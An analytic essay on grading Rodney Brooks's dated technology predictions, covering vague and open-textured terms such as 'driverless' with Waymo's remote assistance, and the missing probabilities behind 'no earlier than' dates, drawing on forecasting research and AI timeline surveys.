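The computer Go example has a firmer source. In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, George Johnson of the *New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of the game. Hut said that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Read as "no earlier than 2097", the prediction would have failed by 81 years, but Hut's "may be" allowed for an earlier date.

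Dated statements of this kind are harder to find in mathematics, where AI has recently solved several famous problems. Armstrong and Sotala observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, because insight is hard to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They thought its age suggested that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026. This doesn't refute them, since they gave no date and the proof took another fourteen years.

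People remember stories like Wright's and Hut's because the predictions failed so badly. A correct prediction in 1901 that nobody would land on the Moon for fifty years would be less memorable. Some of the stories are also hard to check. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer as saying of a ten-seat aircraft that "There will never be a bigger plane built", but give neither the engineer's name nor a date.

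A collection of such failures therefore can't show how often "not in my lifetime" turns out to be wrong. That would take a complete set of predictions, chosen before anyone knew the results. Brooks's six NIMLs are a very small set of that kind. None has proved wrong so far, and none has reached its date.

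## Deciding whether the event has happened

Two people can agree about everything a driverless taxi did and still disagree about whether the event date T has arrived, because they understand a word in the prediction differently. The discussion so far has treated T as a date anyone could look up, which is roughly true for a rocket launch.

This can happen because a term is vague, such as "major city", which has clear examples but no sharp boundary. It can also happen because a term, such as "dexterous", comes with no definition, or because a term, such as "flying car", acquires a new public meaning after the forecaster has used it.

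### Vague terms

The 2018 list gives NET 2027 for "regular paying customer orbital flights". Brooks marked this correct in July 2026, a few months before the date arrived. But paying customers had gone into orbit every year from 2021 to 2025, and one company, Axiom, had organised a trip to the International Space Station every year from 2022 to 2025. If "regular" can mean once a year, the prediction was wrong.

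Brooks pointed out that Axiom had no flight in 2026, and that most of its passengers were astronauts from national space agencies, so this wasn't exactly space tourism. The gap in 2026 is a fair objection to calling the flights "regular". The objection about passengers is weaker, because the entry requires only paying customers, and a space agency that buys a seat is a paying customer. In January, Brooks had compared the flights with a "vibrant recurring private flight model", which is a much higher standard than "regular".

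A prediction's vagueness doesn't matter if it would get the same grade under every plausible reading. Brooks also predicted that "a few handfuls" of customers would pay for suborbital flights no earlier than 2020. Brooks counted six such passengers in 2021, and Brooks (2023) counted perhaps 14 in 2022. He decided both times that there were too few. Another grader might have accepted six, but there were no such passengers before 2021, so the prediction was correct whatever number counts as "a few handfuls".

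The robot dog, dated NET 2048, is likely to cause more argument, because it only has to *seem* as intelligent as a real one. An early commenter on Brooks's 2018 post noticed that "seems" would let developers take short cuts, and thought people could have a pet-like social experience with robots within five years. An owner satisfied with such a robot in 2023 could have declared the prediction wrong by 25 years. Brooks partly foresaw this, writing beside the entry that many people mistakenly thought such robots already existed, but he didn't say how to tell whether a robot qualified.

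### Flying cars and a definition that held

Brooks's 2018 criteria for a flying car include being able to drive anywhere a car can and needing only a few hours of training to operate. The public meaning soon moved away from these criteria. By January 2021, Brooks complained that companies were using the term for small aircraft with many rotors that stay where they land until the next take-off. "These are not cars," he wrote. "They are helicopters." Two years later, the term also covered electric air taxis.

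In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story headed "I Test Drove a Flying Car. Get Ready, They're Here." Its writer had flown the Pivotal Helix, a one-seat aircraft that costs $190,000. Brooks recounts that the writer failed his first check ride after three days of severe nausea, needed four more days of training, and could fly only over private farmland or water.

If Brooks had written only "flying car", that headline would have been some evidence against his prediction of "no earlier than 2036". But the Helix clearly fails his definition, because it can't drive on a road and its pilot needs days of training instead of hours.

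A definition published in advance also restrains the forecaster. If a company sells a vehicle in 2035 that meets every condition, Brooks will be wrong, even if the vehicle is noisy and hardly anyone buys it. He can't then add a condition about popularity without readers noticing.

### Open texture

In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition of an ordinary physical thing, however careful, covers every possible case. People use the word "gold" without confusion, but suppose a substance passed every known test for gold and then gave off a new kind of radiation. Or suppose an animal that looked and behaved like a cat suddenly grew to a gigantic size. Past use of "gold" and "cat" doesn't settle what to call these things, because nobody had such cases in mind.

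Waismann called this feature of language "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. A forecaster can remove vagueness by making a term more precise, for example by replacing "major city" with "one of the 20 largest cities". Open texture remains however precise the term is, because nobody can list all the possibilities beforehand.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against taking vehicles into a park plainly covers ordinary cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, which whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about. Hart held that the wording doesn't settle such a case, so a judge has to make a choice, guided by the rule's purpose.

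Someone grading a forecast can find that what happened doesn't clearly fit the forecast's terms. In 2018, Brooks wrote about taxis with drivers and taxis without them. The taxis that arrived have nobody in the driving seat, but they can send a request for help to a person in an office.

### The driverless taxi, 2018 to 2022

Brooks dated four versions of a driverless taxi service. He gave NET 2022 for the first one in a major American city, which could have marked pick-up points, like bus stops, and restrictions on weather and time of day. He gave NET 2025 for such services in ten major cities, with a wider area and cars that also run with drivers at other times, and NET 2028 for 50 of the 100 biggest cities. The most demanding version, at NET 2032, had to pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary locations in one major city, though it could cover only part of the city. He commented that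 Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis could already do this.

He also set a general test for his driverless-car milestones. They were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and the real proof would come when operators were "actually making money at it". But he didn't define "driverless" or mention remote staff.

Brooks defined "driverless" in January 2019, when companies had announced several services but still put a safety driver in every car. He wrote that it means "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". He also ruled out shuttle buses on fixed routes and services that only a few pre-approved people could use.

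The first real test of these rules came that year in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, where Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks (2020) decided that this didn't count, and gave several reasons:

- Chandler was the 84th largest city in the United States, and he didn't think most Americans would call it a major one.
- Waymo had started with a few hundred riders whom it had already approved, and it didn't let them talk about what went wrong. The service had since grown to 1,500 users a month.
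- A remote safety driver watched over every ride, although one person could watch several cars.
- The taxis didn't run in the rain.

These reasons vary in strength. His point about rain conflicts with his own entry, which allows weather restrictions. The rules about approved riders and remote operation were already a year old, so he hadn't invented them for Chandler. Whether the city is big enough is a matter of opinion, and his list uses two different standards. Chandler, the 84th largest city, is too small for the entry on the first service but would count towards the 50 cities in the later entry, which includes any of the 100 biggest.

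Waymo opened the Chandler service to the public in October 2020, which removed the objection about approved riders. Brooks again declined to count it because the cars still had "remote overseers", and Waymo wouldn't say whether each overseer handled more than one car. In January 2022, Brooks marked the entry correct, saying the event hadn't happened "in any meaningful way, even in Chandler". He also now objected that the number of rides was tiny.

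### What a passenger can't see

In 2022, Brooks took three rides in one evening with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, in San Francisco. The service had about 32 cars and ran at night, in good weather, in the less congested parts of the city. In the 2023 scorecard, Brooks called it "truly driverless".

A year later he took this back, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened remotely a few per cent of the time, and he did not count that as driverless. Although he is an expert in robotics, he had not been able to tell from three rides whether the car met his own condition. A rider can see that the driver's seat is empty, but only the company knows whether someone is intervening remotely.

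Brooks responded that unless Waymo clearly stated otherwise, people should assume its cars had the same kind of help. This assumption was sensible after Cruise's admission, but it favours a forecaster who has predicted that driverless taxis won't come soon, because a company's silence then counts as evidence that they haven't arrived. Most people didn't use "driverless" so strictly. In the same week, Hiltzik called the San Francisco cars "driverless robotaxis".

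By January 2025, the entry dated NET 2032 looked likely to be wrong. Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still didn't accept that the event had happened, because there were "humans in the loop" and because regular users like him knew that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped.

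It was for cases like this that Brooks introduced his "hemming and hawing" grade in the same scorecard.

### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers. In a May 2024 blog post on what it calls "fleet response", the company compared the arrangement to phoning a friend. When a situation is ambiguous, the software can send a question to a person, who looks at the camera images and may reply that a lane is closed or propose a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo, the software uses the reply as one more piece of information and controls the steering and brakes throughout.

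Brooks doesn't dispute most of this. He agrees that a remote worker giving high-level commands is different from a driver taking back the wheel. In November 2025, he saw what he took to be an example of such a command outside his house. A lorry was unloading a long pallet on a steep street, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while he stood in its way. It then sat still for a while, turned partly uphill, stopped for a few seconds and drove off. He inferred that someone had been called in and had shown the car where to go, perhaps with a mouse click, and that the car had then planned its own route.

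He argues that a car relying on such help falls short of "level 4", the grade of automation at which a car needs no human driver to take over within a given area and set of conditions. But under the April 2021 revision of the scale by SAE International, the engineering body that publishes it, a car that receives only remote assistance can still be level 4. The revision defines remote assistance as a distant person giving the car information or advice so that the trip can continue, and separates it from remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes in real time.

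A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars rely on staff assistance. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and stationary Waymos blocked many junctions. Waymo explained three days later that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Waymo said it had set up these checks out of caution in its early days and would now let the cars act more decisively.

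The incident supports each side on a different point. Cars stood in the road because staff hadn't answered their requests, so the service depended on human help at least some of the time. But the requests backed up only because far more cars needed help than there were people on duty. If the point of removing the driver is to save the cost of one worker per car, as Brooks himself argues, Waymo had gone a long way towards achieving it.

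Waymo does not publish how often its cars need help. Brooks reports a belief that they need it every few miles. One user in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, had heard from friends that the cars need help less than once every 100 miles.

### Grading the taxi entries under two definitions

The table applies two definitions of "driverless" to the same facts. Under the strict one, no human may help the car from outside. Under the loose one, remote staff may advise it, but nobody may sit in the front seats.

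| Entry | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| First service in a major city, with restrictions, NET 2022 | Held | Failed if Chandler is a major city, otherwise held |
| Ten major cities, NET 2025 | Held | Held |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Open, likely to hold | Open, likely to hold |
| One major city, arbitrary pick-up and drop-off, NET 2032 | Open | Failed in 2024 |

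The definition makes no difference to the two middle rows, because Waymo had reached only three cities by the end of 2024 and five by the end of 2025. The result in the last row depends on whether remote advice is allowed. If it is, Brooks was wrong by eight years. If it isn't, the event hasn't happened, but his prediction could still fail under his own rule, for example if Waymo stopped using remote advisers in 2030.

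Brooks has chosen neither grade. In July 2026, he counted six car predictions still open with dates from 2031 to 2045, in addition to the three NIMLs. Other entries on his list account for all six, so he must regard NET 2032 as closed. Neither definition justifies closing it without calling it wrong. He also doesn't treat "hemming and hawing" as a neutral grade. He wrote that when events haven't come about in the way everyone was promising, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions."

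This grade reflects whether the companies delivered what they promised, which mattered a great deal to Brooks, who wrote his list to counter those promises. But the entry describes a taxi service in a city, so judging how well he forecast it requires knowing whether that service arrived.

Brooks's other reason for rejecting Waymo has a firmer basis, because the published entry itself required "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off. In January 2026, after two dozen rides during 2025, he reported that Waymo chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him right at his house. In 2018, he had imagined either marked stops or complete freedom. Waymo falls between the two, since the passenger names a place and the software picks a spot nearby. This is another case of open texture, and a strict grader could use it to keep the entry open without mentioning remote staff.

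The 2018 test of a viable business could also leave the prediction undecided, because Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year in January 2026 but gave no figure for profit. He didn't rely on this test in his grading, although it was the only general rule he had published alongside the prediction.

### Whether the bar has moved

The Hacker News user sashank_1509 accused Brooks of setting a bar "so broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Even if Waymo announced that people intervened only once in a thousand miles, the user expected Brooks to find a reason not to count it.

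Brooks has a good reply to part of this. He ruled out remote operation in January 2019, before Waymo carried passengers in Chandler without a driver in the car and more than three years before his rides with Cruise. He can't have designed the rule to exclude services that didn't exist yet.

It is less clear that the 2019 wording excludes Waymo. A person who answers a question from a car isn't obviously "operating it remotely", and Waymo would say that its staff don't. Brooks came closer to excluding Waymo in January 2021, before San Francisco had any driverless service, when he listed questions for reporters to put to companies. One was whether a remote person could take over "in any way", including by setting a point on the map to get a stuck car moving again. That describes remote assistance well, but he hadn't made it a condition of the prediction.

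The strongest evidence for the charge is his announcement in July 2026 that he would relax the rule for the 50-city entry, "since the world has changed out from under me", and count services with remote operators. He would still exclude Tesla's taxis, which had safety staff in the car or in a vehicle behind it. The change made his prediction easier to refute, so he wasn't protecting himself. But it also carried little risk for him, because Waymo planned to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have had to expand to fifty within a year.

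If he had relaxed the rule for every taxi entry, he would have had to grade NET 2032 red. Instead, in the same post, he allows remote help when counting cities but treats it as a reason to withhold a red grade in San Francisco. A service with no remote staff and free choice of stops would plainly satisfy him, so the accusation that nothing could goes too far. But "driverless" now has two meanings on his list, and his prediction avoids failure only under the stricter one.

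### Entries about what people think

Several entries on the list predict changes in opinion, which are harder to date than the arrival of a machine. One concerns the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning". In January 2024, Brooks called ChatGPT and similar systems the "indisputable next big thing".

Few people would deny that large language models were big, but they are hard to count as "beyond" deep learning because they are deep neural networks. Brooks describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. In January 2022, he had looked at the candidates at the time, including transformers, the network design behind these models, and found that they all derived from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". A year later, he thought opinion was converging on "neuro-symbolic"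 AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on logic and symbols.

By the standard Brooks used in 2022, the event hasn't happened, and the upper limit doesn't pass until the end of 2027. A remark he made in January 2018 supports the more generous grade. A reader called Yann had objected that the general idea of deep learning wasn't going away, and Brooks answered that he meant only the hype around it. He said there would be a new "poster child" for AI, and that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention it more often than deep learning. On that reading, language models easily qualify. Brooks could have checked this by counting mentions in applications, but he cited no such figures when he graded the entry.

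He was also generous about the prediction that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that "the era of Deep Learning is over". In January 2020, he judged that opinion writers were saying this but reporters weren't yet. A year later, he marked it as achieved, mainly because of an article in *The Economist*. The headline said an understanding of AI's limitations was "starting to sink in", and the subheading said many people felt AI had failed to deliver.

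Brooks commented that the magazine had come to terms with deep learning "having been oversold", which is a weaker claim than the one in the entry, because a technology can disappoint people without being finished. A strict grader would mark the BY date as missed unless at least one news story had declared the era over. Deep learning went on to dominate the field, but that doesn't affect the grade, because the entry predicted what the press would write, not whether the press would be right.

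Brooks judged himself more harshly on venture capitalists, the subject of his first red grade. Although he had warned that nobody could date their change of mind exactly, he decided that "many" of them had already worked out the weakness of "X + Deep Learning" plans. He cited no survey or investment figures. The entry is unclear about whether it means some investors, most or nearly all. If it means nearly all, the prediction may still be true, but if it means some, it was false from the first day, because some had surely worked it out before he published.

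The admission is a sign of his honesty, but readers can learn little from it about his accuracy, because nobody else could have checked it. Outsiders could check the entry on taxis in San Francisco much more easily, and he avoided a red there.

In a fourth entry, he predicted that, no earlier than 2022, the press and researchers would move beyond the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In January 2022, he declared that 2022 would be "the switchover year", then asked in brackets whether he was guilty of confirmation bias. A year later, he reported that the test was missing from the coverage of ChatGPT. He was relying on his impression of what he had read, so someone who reads different newspapers might well disagree.

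### An assistant with a memory

Brooks predicted the deployment in 2025 of a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and "does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". In January 2024, he thought ChatGPT had met the second condition, and that people could now talk to it aloud. It had not met the first because it could remember only the text of the current conversation. In January 2026, he judged the goal still unmet.

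By then the products had changed. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and Google and Anthropic added similar features to their assistants later that year. These features generally save notes or find relevant passages in old chats, then add them to the text the model reads before it answers. An assistant that recalls in October what someone told it in May has long-term context in the ordinary sense of the term.

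Brooks didn't discuss these features, but he wrote that language models would need "some form of episodic memory", meaning a record of particular past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself. Stored conversations are arguably a crude episodic memory, but they don't update the model. He also wanted an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which is more demanding than anything in the 2018 entry.

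On a literal reading, the first half of the entry came true on time. The second half has become more doubtful since Brooks conceded it, because many readers have learned to recognise chatbots' stock phrases. A grader could therefore reasonably call the prediction correct or half correct. Brooks lost a success here by applying a stricter standard, which counts against the idea that he always interprets his entries to suit himself.

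### A handshake as a test

The entry on robot hands, due by 2040, reads only "Dexterous robot hands generally available". A reader called Paul asked how anyone would define a dexterous hand, and suggested that people had to agree on a test before they could predict a date. Brooks told him he was being pedantic and said he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it.

He was joking, but he hasn't published a more serious test for the entry. The test matters because a hand could give a convincing handshake and still be unable to pick up a coin. His 2026 scorecard mentions abilities that would make better tests, such as grasping an object that is out of sight or handling several small objects at once with one hand. But he mentioned them to criticise the makers of humanoid robots, and didn't attach them to the prediction.

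Machines are also improving in a way the entry may not cover. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better than any jointed robot hand at picking items out of a jumbled pile. He also suggests that "the new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose", with different grippers for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. If warehouses everywhere use such grippers in 2035, one reader will conclude that dexterous robots are generally available, and another will reply that a suction cup isn't a hand. The handshake would settle the argument in favour of the second reader, but it requires Brooks to take part, and he will be 85 for most of 2040.

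## The probability that a bracket leaves unstated

A date limit doesn't show how confident its author was, even when everyone agrees on whether and when the event happened. Someone who predicts "NET 2028" for delivery robots might put the chance of reaching 2028 without them at 51% or at 99%.

The two beliefs call for different plans. Suppose a courier firm could spend £1 million now to prepare for the robots, and would lose £10 million if they came before 2028 and it wasn't ready. On the first belief, the chance of that loss is 49%, so waiting costs £4.9 million on average and the firm should spend the money. On the second, the chance is 1%, so waiting costs £100,000 on average and the firm should keep it. In general, a precaution is worth buying when the chance of an early arrival is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The loss must therefore be at least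 a little over twice the cost at 51%, and more than a hundred times the cost at 99%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. Written as date brackets, these forecasts become "by 2040" and "no earlier than 2041". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would make "no earlier than 2041" wrong, even though someone who gave a 30% chance had thought such a result quite possible.

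Forecasters with similar probabilities can also look like opponents. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone at the bottom of that range could honestly write NET 2028, and someone at the top could write BY 2027. The NET 2028 label would also fit the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who had predicted that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a similar but not identical event, and Marcus evidently thought it much less likely than 35%.

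A stated probability also lets readers see when a forecaster changes their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that update, had previously given a 50% chance of an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By the time of the update, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A sceptic whose confidence in NET 2028 fell from 99% to 51% over the same period could have kept writing "NET 2028".

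### What readers hear

In January 2018, a reader called Michael told Brooks that his six-year-old daughter had asked whether robots would do all the work when she grew up. Michael looked at Brooks's prediction for robots that carry a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door, which Brooks expected to be deployed no earlier than 2028. He worked out that his daughter would be about 16 "when a robot could do all 'the work'". He had read the earliest possible year as the year of arrival, and had treated a prediction about one chore as if it covered all of them. Brooks answered Michael's question about an online course but did not address the date.

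Other early readers seem to have done something similar. One thought the dates "seem reasonable, even a bit optimistic", and another found the first Mars landing a little optimistic. Calling a lower limit optimistic is odd unless you are treating it as the expected date, because someone who expects cargo on Mars in 2035 can still agree with NET 2026. Brooks encouraged this reading by calling 2026 optimistic himself. The reader from Metaculus who asked whether each date marked a 50% chance had noticed that the probability was unstated.

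These are a few comments on one blog, but the mistake is easy to explain. People usually expect a speaker to say the most useful thing they can. If a friend who expects to arrive at nine tells you "no earlier than six", you have reason to be annoyed, even though the statement was true. So readers assume that a forecaster who names 2028 expects the event that year or soon after.

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen argues in his 2008 paper, *More Than X Is a Lot*, that listeners take a single limit as a hint about whether the speaker finds the amount large or small. Two people who each paid £50 for a meal might say it cost "at least £45" and "less than £55", and the first sounds like a complaint. By the same reasoning, "no earlier than 2028" suggests that the speaker thinks other people's dates are too early. That is a fair impression of Brooks's attitude, but it doesn't show how confident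 he is.

A window gives readers more information, but they can misread it. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which people saw predicted ranges for the yearly rainfall of fictitious towns, then estimated how likely the rainfall was to fall within various distances of the middle. They more often spread the probability too evenly across a range when it was wide enough to be nearly certain to contain the actual rainfall. A reader of Brooks's window for dexterous hands, NET 2030 and BY 2040, might likewise assume that 2031 was as likely as 2035, whether or not Brooks thought so.

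### Adding a word

A forecaster could add "probably" or "almost certainly" to the date, but people can take such words to mean very different odds. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of national estimates, discovered this after his office wrote in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20–80 to 80–20.

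The same problem arose ten years later, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba before he approved it. They reported that it had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took as encouragement. According to *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures, according to a history of the invasion quoted by Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

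Publishing definitions of probability words doesn't fully solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers disagreed widely, and their answers tended to be less extreme than the official definitions, even when they could consult them. The researchers recommended printing the number next to the word.

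Even readers who understood the words perfectly would lose information, because each word covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each probability into broader categories, including those that intelligence analysts are told to use, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss didn't depend on forecasts close to 0% or 100%, on short time horizons, or on the choice of scoring formula.

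If probabilities are rounded to the midpoints of three equal categories, forecasts of 70% and 99% both become about 83%. This loses useful information if the forecasters had good reasons for saying 70% on some questions and 99% on others. A date limit with no stated probability is even less precise. At most, it shows that the author thinks the limit is more likely than not to hold, so rounding to the midpoint of that range would turn both 51% and 99% into 75%.

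The tournament's questions mostly closed within about a year, and nobody has run the same test on forecasts three decades ahead. Fine distinctions may matter less at that range, since a forecaster who can tell 70% from 75% for next spring's election probably can't do so for a robot dog in 2048. But the difference between 51% and 99% probably still carries some information.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

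Once a forecaster agrees to give a probability, the questioner can either fix the year and ask how likely the event is by then, or fix the probability and ask for the year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that used both methods. Some researchers estimated how likely a milestone was within one, five and ten years, while others estimated how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

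*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that the two methods are logically equivalent. A person who sees a 10% chance by 2030 should answer "10%" if asked about 2030 and "2030" if asked about 10%. But the AI researchers surveyed for the paper in 2016 did not treat the questions as equivalent, and neither did respondents in later rounds.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each person was randomly assigned one style of question for the whole survey. One question asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who had to name a year and after 34 years among those who had to give probabilities, a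 difference due entirely to how the question was asked.

Those figures come from smooth curves that the researchers fitted to everyone's answers. The gap also appears in the raw answers, which addresses the economist's likely worry that the curves created it. The table gives the medians published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the same data.

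| Researchers who had to name a year | Researchers who had to give a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% likely within 5 years | 10% likely within 10 years |
| 50% likely within 20 years | 30% likely within 20 years |
| 90% likely within 50 years | 50% likely within 40 years |

The top row matters most to a sceptic. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening before a certain date is 90% confident in that date as a lower limit. Counting from late 2023, the typical researcher would have put that limit around 2028 when asked for a year, and around 2033 when asked for a probability.

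The gap also appears for narrower events. Among people asked to give probabilities, the median answer for the automation of shop sales work was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose a year after 2043.

People with very different beliefs can also give the same date. In Adamczewski's figures, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, but the middle 70% of answers ran from 0% to 50%. Almost everyone in that range could have written "no earlier than October 2033", and a reader who saw only those words would have thought the researchers agreed.

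Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues weight the two equally. Brooks's method resembles the one that asks for a year, except that he never fixed the probability. If he leans the same way as the researchers, then starting from a list of years and asking himself how likely each event was by then would have led him to choose later dates, or to be less sure of other people's early ones. An easy way to find out is to answer both kinds of question and look for contradictions. Someone who writes NET 2035 with 90% confidence implies a 10% chance that the event happens before 2035. If they then give a 3% chance by 2035 when asked directly, they have to decide which answer to keep.

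The choice of event can matter even more than the style of question. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, could be automated. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116 for occupations and by 2047 for tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers don't know what caused the gap. The questions differed in a few other ways, and people may have thought of jobs as involving more physical work.

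These numbers are now best read as a record of what researchers believed in 2023. The same survey put the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, 27 years away, and Grace and colleagues listed it among the slowest of 39 tasks. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was solved within three years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical tournaments, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. This favours the set of 2023 answers with the earlier dates, though that may be a coincidence, because if everyone's forecasts were too late, whichever question drew earlier dates would look better.

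AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. The subtitle of its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought".

A more recent panel estimated separately whether AGI would arrive and when, two questions that a single date combines. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the chance that most of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

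The headline "AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that AGI never arrives. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. So a typical panellist could write NET 2040 with about 80% confidence, or NET 2051 with about 60%. Both confidence figures include the chance that AGI never arrives.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster's stated probability can still be inaccurate. When people give a range and say how sure they are that it contains the truth, the truth usually falls outside more often than they expect. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) asked questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Participants gave a range that they were, say, 80% sure contained the correct answer. The ranges contained it much less often than that, and some were only 40% as wide as they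 needed to be.

People also did better when they considered the low end and the high end as separate questions, perhaps because they thought of different evidence for each. This suggests that someone writing a window should fully answer "what is the earliest this could happen?" before turning to the latest.

If Brooks's windows had the same fault, his NET dates would tend to be too late and his BY dates too early. But without a stated confidence, nobody can tell whether his windows are too narrow, because windows that he thought had a 60% chance of containing the event should miss about 40% of the time.

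### Marcus's confidence labels

Marcus makes yearly predictions, such as that AGI won't arrive in the coming year. For 2025, he partly addressed the missing probabilities by marking how confident he was in his predictions. He later counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct.

The label shows readers which predictions he would most mind getting wrong. It also groups those claims in advance, so he can't later dismiss a failed one as only a guess. Brooks's list has neither feature.

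But "high confidence" is still a verbal category, and we can't infer from the score what probability Marcus meant by it. If he meant 80%, he would get 16 or more of the 17 predictions right about 12% of the time. If he meant 99%, he would get at least one wrong about 16% of the time. His result is therefore compatible with almost any probability in between. These calculations also assume that the predictions were independent, which they probably weren't, since several depended on whether language models would improve as quickly as their makers hoped. One breakthrough could have made several of them wrong.

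His predictions for 2026 have no individual labels. Instead, he predicted that the list as a whole would be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas. That is useful to know, and he could have put a number on it in the same space by writing "I expect to get five of these seven right."

### The case for leaving the number out

Brooks's 2018 post contains an example of invented percentages. He wrote that human-level intelligence was "less than 1%" complete and that nobody had ideas for reaching 5%. He then admitted making the figures up, and apologised in case he had inflated them by a factor of ten or more. A probability for a robot dog in 2048 might be no better, but readers might trust it because it would look like the result of a calculation.

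This argument would apply equally to the date 2048. Brooks chose it over 2045 and 2060 without a formula, yet nobody accuses him of false precision, because readers understand that the date is a judgement. If he can judge the date to the nearest year, he can surely say whether his confidence in it is nearer 60% or 95%.

An older objection is that probabilities make no sense for events that happen only once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace it to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and note the usual reply that every event is unique in some way. Tomorrow's weather has never occurred before, but forecasters group it with similar days. The difficulty is deciding which past cases are similar enough, and it is severe for household robots. The tournament results show that people can make informative distinctions about one-off political events, so Friedman and colleagues conclude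 that explicit probabilities are justified "even in domains as complex as world politics".

I find a narrower defence more persuasive on Brooks's behalf.

A forecaster can have no idea when something will happen and still be sure that it won't happen soon. Brooks wrote in 2018 that few people would believe any predicted date for practical fusion power. Yet most people would readily have agreed that it wouldn't arrive by 2019. A lower limit lets such a forecaster state what they know without inventing probabilities for most years.

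That is a good reason to publish only a lower limit, but the forecaster should still state how confident they are in it. One rough figure is enough. By writing "NET 2028, at least 95% sure", the forecaster makes no claim about 2040 but gives the courier firm enough to decide what to do. A forecaster who can't choose between 80% and 95% can give both.

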